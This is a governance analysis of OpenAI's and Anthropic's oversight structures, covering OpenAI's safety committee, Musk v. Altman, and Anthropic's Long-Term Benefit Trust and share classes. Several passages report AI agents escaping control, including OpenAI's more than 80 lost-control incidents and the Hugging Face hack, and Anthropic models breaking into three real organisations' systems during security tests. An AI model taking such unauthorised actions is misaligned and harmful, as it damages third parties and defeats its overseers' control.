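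The committee also depends on employees feeling free to speak. In October 2026 three dismissed safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to it and two other oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say the way OpenAI handled their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They deny leaking information about models that are harder to monitor and say they followed the company's norms. The letter gives only their side, so it can't settle whether OpenAI had good reasons to dismiss them. Either way, fear among the remaining staff would reduce what they tell the committee.

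OpenAI may have improved the committee's expertise in September, when Paul Christiano joined it as the second director to serve only on the Foundation's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He said he was joining because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion.

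The other nine directors also sit on the company's board. Two of them, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July and run businesses that are OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain reported that six of the ten directors serving before Christiano arrived had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. These ties make the Foundation's board less likely to back the committee in a costly dispute with the company, though they don't prove that anyone has voted for profit over safety.

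Outside experts could supply some of the missing information. On 16 November OpenAI announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Their work would help the committee most if they could report to it without going through management.

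Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". So far, outsiders can verify little about the committee. OpenAI's first annual report on its mission was an obvious place to explain the two delays and what the committee knew before July. The conditions required the report by about the end of October 2026, and OpenAI had not published it by early September.

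### Investigators from outside

State and federal officials began seeking the missing information themselves. California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September, then served a subpoena that also covered other cybersecurity incidents (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it looked forward to providing information and had already strengthened its safeguards and notified affected organisations, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

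A coalition of 15 states led by Iowa's attorney general also asked OpenAI about the attack, Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, formally demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

Bonta's lawsuit of 16 November alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had publicly reported only 27. These incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address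 the problem.

California is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the Foundation and the company would each owe $200,000, which would hardly deter a business of this size. A court might count violations differently, but the more important demand is for an order changing how OpenAI works. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to use monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Such an order would apply during development, where the committee's power is least certain.

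### What a stock-market listing could change

OpenAI's finance chief told staff in August that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. By September, Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* was calling the listing "now-delayed". Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's power to appoint and remove directors, and the committee's contractual approval right, will remain in place after the listing.

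A listing would not by itself cancel these powers, but selling new shares would reduce the Foundation's percentage of the stock. Not For Private Gain estimates that the Foundation's stake may already have fallen from 26 to 22.3 per cent after OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. With one vote per share, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would then take about 86 per cent of the other shareholders' votes, down from about 90 per cent at the conversion.

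If OpenAI listed its shares, outsiders might be able to read the agreement that defines the committee's approval right, because American securities rules generally require listed companies to file their most important contracts. But investors may also press the directors to avoid delaying launches, since each delay would show in the share price.

If a stock market listing required changes to the mission article or new shares that vote on directors, the Foundation's board would have to approve them, and most of that board's members are currently also directors of the company.

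## Musk v. Altman: who may enforce a developer's mission in court

If the OpenAI Foundation's directors approved changes that abandoned its mission, someone with legal standing would have to take them to court. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, brought such a case in August 2024. He lost on 18 May 2026 because a jury found he had sued too late. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI abandoned its mission.

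### Who can sue over a charity's purpose

Delaware's attorney general counts all of humanity as OpenAI's beneficiaries, but a member of the public normally can't sue on that basis. If every beneficiary could sue, any critic could take a charity to court, and the charity would spend its donations on defending itself. The law therefore makes the attorney general the public's single representative, which leaves the public without a remedy if the attorney general does nothing.

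California's Supreme Court loosened this rule in *Holt* (1964), which allowed trustees and other people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust to sue as well. The people who manage a charity are few and have a duty to look after it, so their lawsuits were unlikely to become harassment. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's case, traces what followed in a January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw).

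It is harder to say whether donors can sue. Under the 1959 Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of the law, the settlor (the person who creates a trust) could not sue to enforce a charitable trust, but under the 2012 edition the settlor can. Between the two editions, a California appeal court let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles, over a professorship in heart surgery that the donor had paid for. However, a gift creates a trust only if the donor gave it for a specific purpose, such as medical research, rather than for the charity's general purposes.

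None of this helps against a public benefit corporation, where only stockholders above the ownership threshold can sue over the balancing duty.

### Twenty-six claims and a refused injunction

Musk sued in federal court in Oakland, California. By November 2024 his complaint contained 26 claims, and his co-plaintiffs were his AI company xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who had worked for him. The defendants included OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. Musk also named Attorney General Bonta as a defendant because Bonta had not responded to requests to join the case as a plaintiff.

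Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case is pending. Among other things, it would have barred OpenAI from taking any step towards becoming a for-profit business. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 in the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). The evidence that a trust existed consisted of emails, with no contract or gift document, and she called the question "a toss-up". But she also wrote that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion causes "significant and irreparable harm", and offered a fast trial that autumn.

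The trial began in April 2026, six months after OpenAI completed its conversion, so Musk was by then asking the court to undo the restructuring rather than prevent it.

Musk and Zilis also accused OpenAI's leaders of self-dealing, meaning transactions in which directors had a personal financial interest. The judge dismissed this claim for lack of standing. California's statute lets only the corporation, its current members, directors and officers, the attorney general, or a private person authorised by the attorney general (a "relator") bring such a claim. Musk and Zilis had both left OpenAI, and the attorney general had not answered their request for relator status. A director who resigns in protest at self-dealing may therefore lose the right to sue over it.

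### The claims that reached trial

In January 2026 OpenAI tried to end the remaining mission claims without a trial, arguing first that a donor could not sue at all. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, had similarly argued in Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot control a nonprofit's choice to convert. The judge followed the newer Restatement and held that Musk had standing. She applied California law even though OpenAI is a Delaware charity, because its assets, main office and alleged breaches were all in California. The choice of California law probably mattered a great deal, since donors are generally said to have no right to sue in Delaware.

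OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up any legal interest in his gifts because he had made them through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds. The sponsor of such a fund owns the money a donor puts in, and the donor can only advise on where it goes. The judge disagreed, because the sponsors had sent the money to OpenAI on Musk's advice. She wrote that a contrary ruling would make a large number of charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

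That left the question of what the gifts were for. Musk said he had given them on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and be open source. The judge thought the evidence could support either side, so the claim went to trial. The jury's verdict covered two claims against OpenAI and its leaders, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit). Microsoft faced a claim that it had aided the breach.

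Musk wanted the court to reverse the restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs. He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up as much as $180 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Other reports put the figure at $150 billion, which is nearly 4,000 times what Musk gave. Musk's expert attributed 50 to 75 per cent of OpenAI's value to his contributions.

### The verdict and its exact ground

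The nine jurors were advisory, because the judge decides claims of this type herself. They deliberated for less than two hours. The first questions on their verdict form were about whether Musk had sued in time. They found that he had brought both the trust claim and the unjust enrichment claim too late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account of the case. Under the form's instructions, jurors who gave those answers were to skip the questions about whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

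Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He filed on 5 August 2024, so the trust claim was too late if he had known of the conduct before 5 August 2021. Swift and Miller (2026) report in *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* that the jury found he had. When the trust claim failed, so did the claim against Microsoft.

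There was plenty of evidence that Musk knew early on about the conduct he later sued over. He testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled". Altman sent him the proposed terms of the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually, and that he learned the full extent of the change only in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. The jury's finding seems reasonable given what he wrote in 2020, but his argument points to a weakness in private enforcement. When a developer abandons its mission slowly, a donor who sues early may have too little evidence to win, but may miss the deadline by waiting for more.

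Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". He was right that nobody had ruled on the merits, but he might have lost on those too. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified for OpenAI that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm, which had made the nonprofit far richer (CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*).

### After the verdict

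Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims from the bench, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's verdict, which she adopted in writing on 20 May. Musk said he would appeal. According to Slashdot's *Elon Musk Loses Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, which reproduces a Reuters report, she suggested that he would struggle because when he knew enough to sue is a question of fact. Appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact.

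The use of an advisory jury may give Musk an argument on appeal. Northwestern University law professor Shari Diamond says in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. The appeal judges would have to review Gonzalez Rogers's own decision, and she did not spend months writing detailed findings, as a judge sitting alone might have done.

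Musk can't normally appeal until the whole case ends, so on 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's account, which runs to August 2026, reports no decision on that request and no notice of appeal. xAI's appeal against OpenAI is a separate case about alleged theft of trade secrets.

A second phase of the case, covering antitrust and false advertising claims, is continuing. In June the judge expressed doubt about those claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for fuller arguments before deciding. On 1 July she appointed a mediator to try to settle everything, including OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk and xAI.

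### What the case left open

In Musk v. Altman, a federal judge held that a founding donor has standing to sue an AI developer's charity in California, even if he gave through intermediaries and the charity is incorporated elsewhere. Other trial judges don't have to follow her, though they may find her reasoning persuasive.

Nobody decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had breached it or whether Microsoft had helped. The jury also didn't decide OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*).

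It is also unclear whether a court would order a developer to undo a restructuring. The best evidence is from March 2025, when the judge wrote that she saw nothing unfair in preserving OpenAI's corporate form if a trust existed and the case moved quickly. That supports stopping a conversion before it happens, but because of the verdict she did not have to decide whether to reverse one afterwards.

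The jury's finding depended on what Musk knew, so it would not automatically defeat a claim by an attorney general or a donor who learned the facts later. A claim challenging only the October 2025 conversion might also be in time, although OpenAI would presumably argue that it repeated the old complaint.

None of the remedies Musk sought would have directly stopped a training run, blocked a release or withdrawn a model, though removing Altman and Brockman would have changed who made those decisions. The two conditions he said were attached to his donations were not safety rules. If a court had enforced the open-source condition literally, OpenAI might have had to publish the weights of its models, and nobody could have withdrawn them afterward. A donor can enforce only the purpose of the gift, which may have little to do with what the public now needs.

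### What the trial made public

Before a trial, each side can demand the other's documents and question witnesses under oath. Musk obtained Brockman's private notes this way. In 2017, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" After telling Musk that he supported the nonprofit structure, he wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him. The notes suggest that Brockman knew his assurances might be false, though he was writing privately while the founders were still arguing about what to do.

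The evidence about OpenAI's structure, which the judge summarised in her January ruling, is more useful for judging its safeguards:

- After creating the for-profit arm in 2019, OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit.
- Investors could receive more than $250 billion before the nonprofit got any of the remaining profit.
- Microsoft's returns were capped at $20 billion on its first $1 billion, $12 billion on the next $2 billion, and $60 billion on the $10 billion it invested in 2023. The last cap was to rise by 20 per cent a year from January 2025.
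- In February 2022 Altman discussed a restructuring with Microsoft, and one objective was to remove the nonprofit from formal control.

Microsoft's caps began at about seven times its total investment, far below the 100 times that OpenAI had offered its earliest investors. But if the annual increases compound, the $60 billion cap would reach about $370 billion after ten increases. The 2022 discussion was 21 months before the board dismissed Altman and more than two years before the public heard of a plan to end the nonprofit's control.

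The trial also produced sworn testimony from the former directors and the only public account of the two model delays that the Safety and Security Committee had requested. The attorneys general may have seen some of this material during their reviews, but they did not publish it. By contrast, the US District Court for the Northern District of California required lawyers to make each day's admitted exhibits public by 3 p.m. (*Pretrial Order No. 1*, 2026) and streamed live audio from 4 May.

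Litigation has serious limits as a form of oversight. Brockman's notes became public more than eight years after he wrote them, too late to affect any decision they describe. The judge also kept the jury from hearing what the attorneys general had decided or what the law firm WilmerHale had found about Altman's dismissal, because she did not want a trial within the trial. Executives who saw what happened to Brockman may also write less down, leaving less evidence for later investigators.

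### A remedy for passive officials or a weapon for competitors

The case for private enforcement goes back to *Holt*, where the court saw "no rule or policy against supplementing the Attorney General's power". Officials have limited budgets and many charities to supervise. Musk had the money to pursue OpenAI through a three-week trial, where he forced it to answer in public questions that no official had publicly asked it. Bonta's decision not to object to the conversion did not block the suit. His agreement with OpenAI provides that it has "no impact on any other case", as the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted before the trial.

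But the officials did take some action. Delaware's attorney general opened her review two months after Musk sued, and she and Bonta secured the conditions on OpenAI's conversion. Musk won no change to OpenAI's structure in court. His lawsuit may have given the officials more leverage in 2025, though there is no direct evidence of this.

OpenAI called the lawsuit part of a "pattern of harassment" by a competitor (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). Considerable evidence supports this. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it gave up its own public benefit status three months before he sued. The injunction he requested would also have barred OpenAI from discouraging its investors from funding xAI. In February 2025 he and other buyers offered about $97.4 billion for all of OpenAI's assets, and the judge said this offer undermined his claim that a transfer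 would cause irreparable harm.

Musk's motives can affect what he asks for as a private plaintiff and what he might accept to drop the case, though they don't make Brockman's notes any less genuine. The mediation covers claims that have no final judgment, which presumably include the ones about OpenAI's mission. Musk could therefore give up his appeal in return for something that helps xAI, and because mediation is confidential, the public might never learn what he got. An attorney general can also settle for too little, but usually doesn't own a competing company that could benefit from the deal.

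Relator status is a possible compromise, since it lets a private plaintiff pay for the case while an attorney general decides who is fit to bring it. It did not work here because Bonta had not answered Musk's request by the time the judge ruled. Requiring attorneys general to answer by a deadline and give written reasons for a refusal would make it harder for them to block a case by ignoring a request.

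## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elect most of its board. This gives the Trust influence before the board makes a decision, whereas a lawsuit over a developer's mission usually reaches court after the decision it challenges. The Trust can elect and remove directors who have the power to stop a training run, block a release or withdraw a model, but it cannot do these things itself.

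### The design of 2023

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose charter commits it to building and running advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. When it announced the trust in 2023, Anthropic argued that this legal form was not enough. It lets directors weigh the public's interests, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them, so their incentives still favour profit.

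The argument depends on externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a deal. Customers can refuse to buy a product, but people harmed in an AI-assisted attack have no such choice. Anthropic thought AI might create larger externalities than any earlier technology. It intended the trust for extreme cases, such as a choice between checking a model for catastrophic risks and being first to market. It did not expect the trust to interfere in everyday business, where it thought safety and profit mostly agreed.

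The trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic. The company said they would have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so neither managers nor investors choose later trustees.

The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic balances the interests of investors and the public, as Delaware law already requires of its directors. They have no duty to put safety first, and a trustee who tried to stop every risky model, whatever the cost to investors, might be breaking the trust's rules. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must consider only the mission when they decide safety issues.

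*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the designers' account, describes a purpose trust, which has no beneficiary to sue the trustees. The trust agreement instead allows the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, to enforce it. The people who can sue the trustees are therefore largely the people whose incentives the trust exists to counter. They could presumably win only if the trustees broke the trust's terms, so they have no general power to overrule the trustees. Nobody can sue on the public's behalf if the trustees do too little, probably not even a state attorney general, because the trust is not a charity.

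### When the trust gained its majority

The trust's power comes from a class of stock, Class T, which Anthropic created in 2023. This stock first let the trust elect one of five directors, then two, then three.

Accounts differ on when the majority was due. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would come within four years, and Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, gives September 2027 as the promised date. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post on the website AI Lab Watch, quotes a copy of the company's charter that the post's author obtained from the State of Delaware. A reader's comment below the post adds that the charter defined the final date for the majority as the earlier of 24 May 2027 and eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. Anthropic raised the money quickly, so the trust became entitled to elect two directors in July 2024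 and three in November 2024.

The trust was slow to use its right to elect directors. It was supposed to elect its first in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce that director, Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent, until May 2024. The trust's appointees became a majority only on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. By then, the trust had been entitled to a majority for 17 months.

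The Class T stock also entitles the trust to notice of some major actions. Under the 2024 charter, Anthropic had to give the trust five calendar days to intervene before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half of the votes. That is very little time for trustees with other jobs to read a deal, hire lawyers and act. California's attorney general gets 21 days' notice of comparable changes at OpenAI.

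### The failsafe before the listing

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and included a failsafe in case the design turned out badly. A large enough vote of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The 2024 charter allowed this in two ways, both of which became harder a year after the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.

| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
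|---|---|---|
| Separate votes by three groups | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the first-round investors' stock, and of other voting preferred stock | 75 per cent, 50 per cent and 75 per cent respectively |
| One combined vote | 75 per cent of all votes | 85 per cent of all votes |

Neither method counted the trust's own stock. The seven founders hold almost equal numbers of shares, so five of them would hold only about 71 per cent of the founders' stock. From November 2025, the first method therefore required at least six founders to agree. Under the second method, holders of slightly more than 15 per cent of the votes could block a change.

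The charter also required at least 75 per cent of the board to approve weakening the trust, which means six directors on a board of seven. If the trust has chosen four of the seven, at least three of those four must agree. This is strong protection, but it depends on the trustees having used their right to choose directors. Another article of the charter seemed to forbid any weakening of the trust while its stock existed, but the AI Lab Watch author suspected that this was a misreading.

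Before seeing the charter, the same author had worried that investors could easily get rid of the trust. After seeing it, the author worried mainly about the trust agreement, a separate document that Anthropic had not published in 2024 and that might contain simpler ways around the trustees. In a later comment, the author tentatively called the charter's voting thresholds reasonable. According to Fortune (2026), Fried and Reiter count the investors' power to end the trust as an advantage over OpenAI's structure.

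### Five classes of shares

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, owned about 2 per cent of the company. A listing with one vote per share would have left him and the other founders with little say in stockholder votes. In September the company asked its stockholders to approve a new structure that would give the founders collective control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

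*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes most of the resulting share classes, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes the class for employees.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, and 49.9 per cent of the general vote in total | Yes |
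| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| F | Founder LLC, which the seven founders own | 50.1 per cent of the general vote, from a single share | No |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, from a single share | No |

The trust's share elects four of the seven directors. A close reading of the prospectus in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi describes one of those four seats as "trickier" than the others. Four is the smallest possible majority, so any limit on the trust's choice for that seat could make it lose control of the board.

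The number of votes carried by the founders' Class F share varies with the number of Class A votes. If Class A holders have 10 billion votes, the Class F share has about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then issues 2 billion more Class A shares, the Class F share's votes rise to about 12.05 billion. Anthropic can therefore raise any amount of money by issuing Class A shares without reducing the founders' 50.1 per cent.

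Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how the company's Class F share votes. Dario Amodei therefore can't control the vote alone. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, such as 60 to 40, so the Class A stockholders decide.

The founders' votes also no longer depend on how much of the company they own. Together they held about 1.7 billion Class A shares at the end of September, according to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is roughly 10 per cent of the company, based on Lichtenberg's figure of about 5 per cent for a block of 846.8 million shares. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. If they all do, they will own about 2 per cent of the company and still have 50.1 per cent of the general vote.

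Giving away most of their wealth weakens the founders' financial reason to favour profit. But they also manage the company, and managers can misjudge a risk for other reasons, such as attachment to a project or certainty that a rival would handle the technology worse.

According to the prospectus, public investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes. A listing does make it easier for them to sue over the balancing duty, although the lenient legal test still applies. At the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, they need to own $2 million of stock to sue, instead of $30 billion.

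### Who can now overrule the trust

The founders' share carries no vote on the trust's four directors, so the founders can't use it to elect a different majority. The board has to propose any ordinary charter amendment and stockholders have to approve it, so the trust's directors can block an amendment at the first step and the founders at the second.

However, thezvi reports that the founders can overrule the trust if they vote together with the employees. Employees vote through Class E, where almost all votes are allocated in proportion to the shares employees have pledged to charity. An employee who has pledged a lot of stock therefore has more influence over the trust's future than one who has pledged none.

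This favours employees who stand to gain less personally from a higher share price, so it is a better design than giving the votes to the largest shareholders. But employees work for the founders, and they may also want their chosen charities to receive as much as possible. The failsafe described in 2023 served partly to protect investors from the trustees. Its new form also protects management, whose decisions the trust's directors oversee.

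The trust's appointees had held a majority of the board since April, so they could have opposed the charter amendment needed to create the new share classes. They may have thought it safer for the founders to have control than stock market investors. That view is defensible, because large investment funds could have elected the other three directors after an ordinary listing. But the trust's appointees still allowed the people they supervise to gain more power.

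If fewer than three eligible founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, Anthropic takes back the founders' share without payment after a further 450 days (about 18 months in total), according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which cites the final prospectus. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

The employees' Class E shares expire when the founders' share does. The trust keeps its right to choose most of the board, and Class A stockholders elect the rest. The board then divides into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. This slows a hostile takeover, because a buyer can normally replace only about a third of such a board each year.

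### A training run that the trustees want stopped

Suppose that in week 6 of a 14-week training run, the trustees learn that the unfinished model can carry out serious cyberattacks, and they want Anthropic to stop the run. Management wants to finish it and add safeguards afterwards. The three directors the trust did not choose agree with management, and so do two of the four it chose.

1. *The trustees give their advice.* Libnanews notes that the prospectus separates the trust's role of appointing and advising from the powers of the directors. Neither the board nor the managers have to follow the advice, so the run continues.

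2. *The board votes.* Stopping the run takes four votes out of seven, and only two directors are in favour. If all four of the trust's directors had agreed, the board could have ordered a halt the same day and dismissed a chief executive who ignored it.

3. *The trustees decide whether to replace the two directors who disagreed.* One of the five trustee seats was empty in October 2026. If the trustees decide by majority, three of the remaining four have to agree, and a two-two split leaves the board as it is.

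4. *The trust removes the two directors.* It holds the only Class T share, so it doesn't need any other stockholder's vote. But this still leaves two directors in favour of stopping and three against.

5. *The trust finds two replacements.* It has usually taken months to appoint a director. If the trustees have a list of candidates ready and need only four weeks, the new directors join in week 10.

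6. *The new directors study the evidence and vote.* Their legal duties are to the company, so they can't promise the trustees a result in advance. If both want to stop the run, the board votes four to three to do so, perhaps in week 11.

By then the run has only three weeks left. If the search for directors had taken nine weeks, the run would already have finished, and the new board could only have blocked the release. The trust is therefore better suited to stopping a release than a training run, unless the directors already share the trustees' concerns.

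Management has no legal power to reverse the board's decision. The founders' 50.1 per cent does not let them remove the trust's directors or order a restart. They could try to use the failsafe with the employees' help. If that requires an amendment proposed by the board, as charter amendments usually do, the four directors who stopped the run could refuse to propose it. If it doesn't, the founders could call for a vote, but organising one in a listed company would normally take at least several weeks, during which the run would stay stopped.

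Anthropic's board could face the harder problem that OpenAI's board faced in 2023, when staff and Microsoft supported the dismissed chief executive. Anthropic's founders could threaten to leave, and many employees might go with them. Anthropic is in some respects better placed than OpenAI was to survive such a dispute. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so it wouldn't need investors to agree to a share sale during the dispute.

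Anthropic owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, or roughly $4 billion to $5 billion a month, according to a Wall Street Journal estimate quoted by thezvi. Most of this is under contracts it can't cancel. Halting one training run would not waste all of that money, because the same computers can often serve customers. A long halt to all training would put much more of it at risk. Google and Amazon, its two largest cloud suppliers, hold stock without general votes, but they could still pressure the board through the computers they provide.

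### The trust and the promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary rules that link a model's dangerous abilities to the safeguards it needs. The company consults the trustees about changes to the policy, but the board approves the changes. The trustees also receive reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before its release. According to *The Filing*, a post on the blog thesythesis.ai, the trust can also request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports. These rights give the trustees information that most stockholders never see, but a report that arrives just before release can't help them stop the training.

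Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped a promise to pause development if Anthropic did not have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The case for the change is that a pause by one developer may achieve little if others continue. Less careful companies would catch up, and Anthropic would lose revenue, researchers and influence over how the industry treats safety. A company that believes it is safer than its rivals can reasonably think that stopping alone would leave the world worse off.

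However, every developer can make that argument. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead, and it has an interest in the answer. A pause that applies only to a company well ahead of its rivals won't apply in a close race, which is when developers have the strongest reason to cut corners. The board could always have changed the old promise, which was only a policy, but Anthropic has now given up the restraint of having to explain publicly why it was breaking its word.

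The trust took little visible action to protect the promise. Its appointees became a majority of the board seven weeks after the new version took effect. If the trustees had filled the seats they were entitled to in 2024, their directors could have voted down the revision. Those directors might have approved it anyway, since the trustees also have to weigh stockholders' interests and may have found the argument about competitors convincing.

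In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for developers to slow down together. The prospectus is consistent with that position, and thezvi reads it as a commitment to accept outside evaluators inside the company but to slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. The prospectus also presents using AI to build better AI as central to the business, and claims that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. Directors who halted training for long would therefore give up much of the plan on which investors bought their shares.

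Anthropic has itself made narrower halts, stopping some testing and training without withdrawing any model from sale. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

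Management runs both activities, so it presumably ordered the pauses. The pauses are good evidence that Anthropic will interrupt its work after an accident, but they did not test the trust, because there is no sign that the trustees wanted a halt that the managers opposed.

### The critics' case

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the trust exists to act against people with enormous financial incentives. It argued that such an arrangement can easily fail even without sabotage, and that OpenAI's experience showed how far real power can differ from power on paper. The 2024 charter answered some of the post's questions about voting thresholds but could not show how the trustees would behave in a dispute.

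The trust has never publicly removed a director or forced Anthropic to stop anything. This is weak evidence against it, since a trust that chooses good directors might never need to replace them. But its record would look the same if the trustees deferred to management, and its slow appointments make deference harder to dismiss. In mid-2024, two of the five original trustees had left and nobody had replaced them.

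Critics also doubt that the trustees have the right expertise. One of the two who left was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. The four trustees in October 2026 were:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve;
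- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist and government science adviser.

None of the trustees made a career in AI safety, although Anthropic listed that field first among the backgrounds it wanted. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Trustees need to recognise people who would ask good questions about a model, and to stand firm when a company worth more than a trillion dollars objects. They don't have to evaluate models themselves. Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, has more experience of making decisions under such pressure than most AI researchers. But when experts disagree about whether a model is dangerous, trustees without a specialist among them may have to rely on explanations from the managers who want to continue. They could easily fix this by appointing a specialist to the empty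 seat.

The board has a similar gap. KSL reports that its safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official under Donald Trump. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic set up the trust to make the board more independent, but it used the exemption to give a founder a role in choosing directors by putting Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

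Anthropic answers the criticism that the trust is reversible by saying it has to be. Its 2023 announcement said that a design like this is rarely right on the first try, so the company wanted to make the trust hard to undo without making every mistake permanent. It also increased the trust's power gradually, reasoning that a young company needs simple management and that checks become more valuable as the company's effects on the world grow. The seven founders have a similar argument for their own share of control. The prospectus calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

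The argument for flexibility is good, but it would justify giving the failsafe to almost any group that could judge the trustees fairly. Founders and their employees are a poor choice because they would be most tempted to use it when the trust tried to stop their work. The rules could instead have required an attorney general or a court to approve the change first, as judges do for many alterations to charitable trusts.

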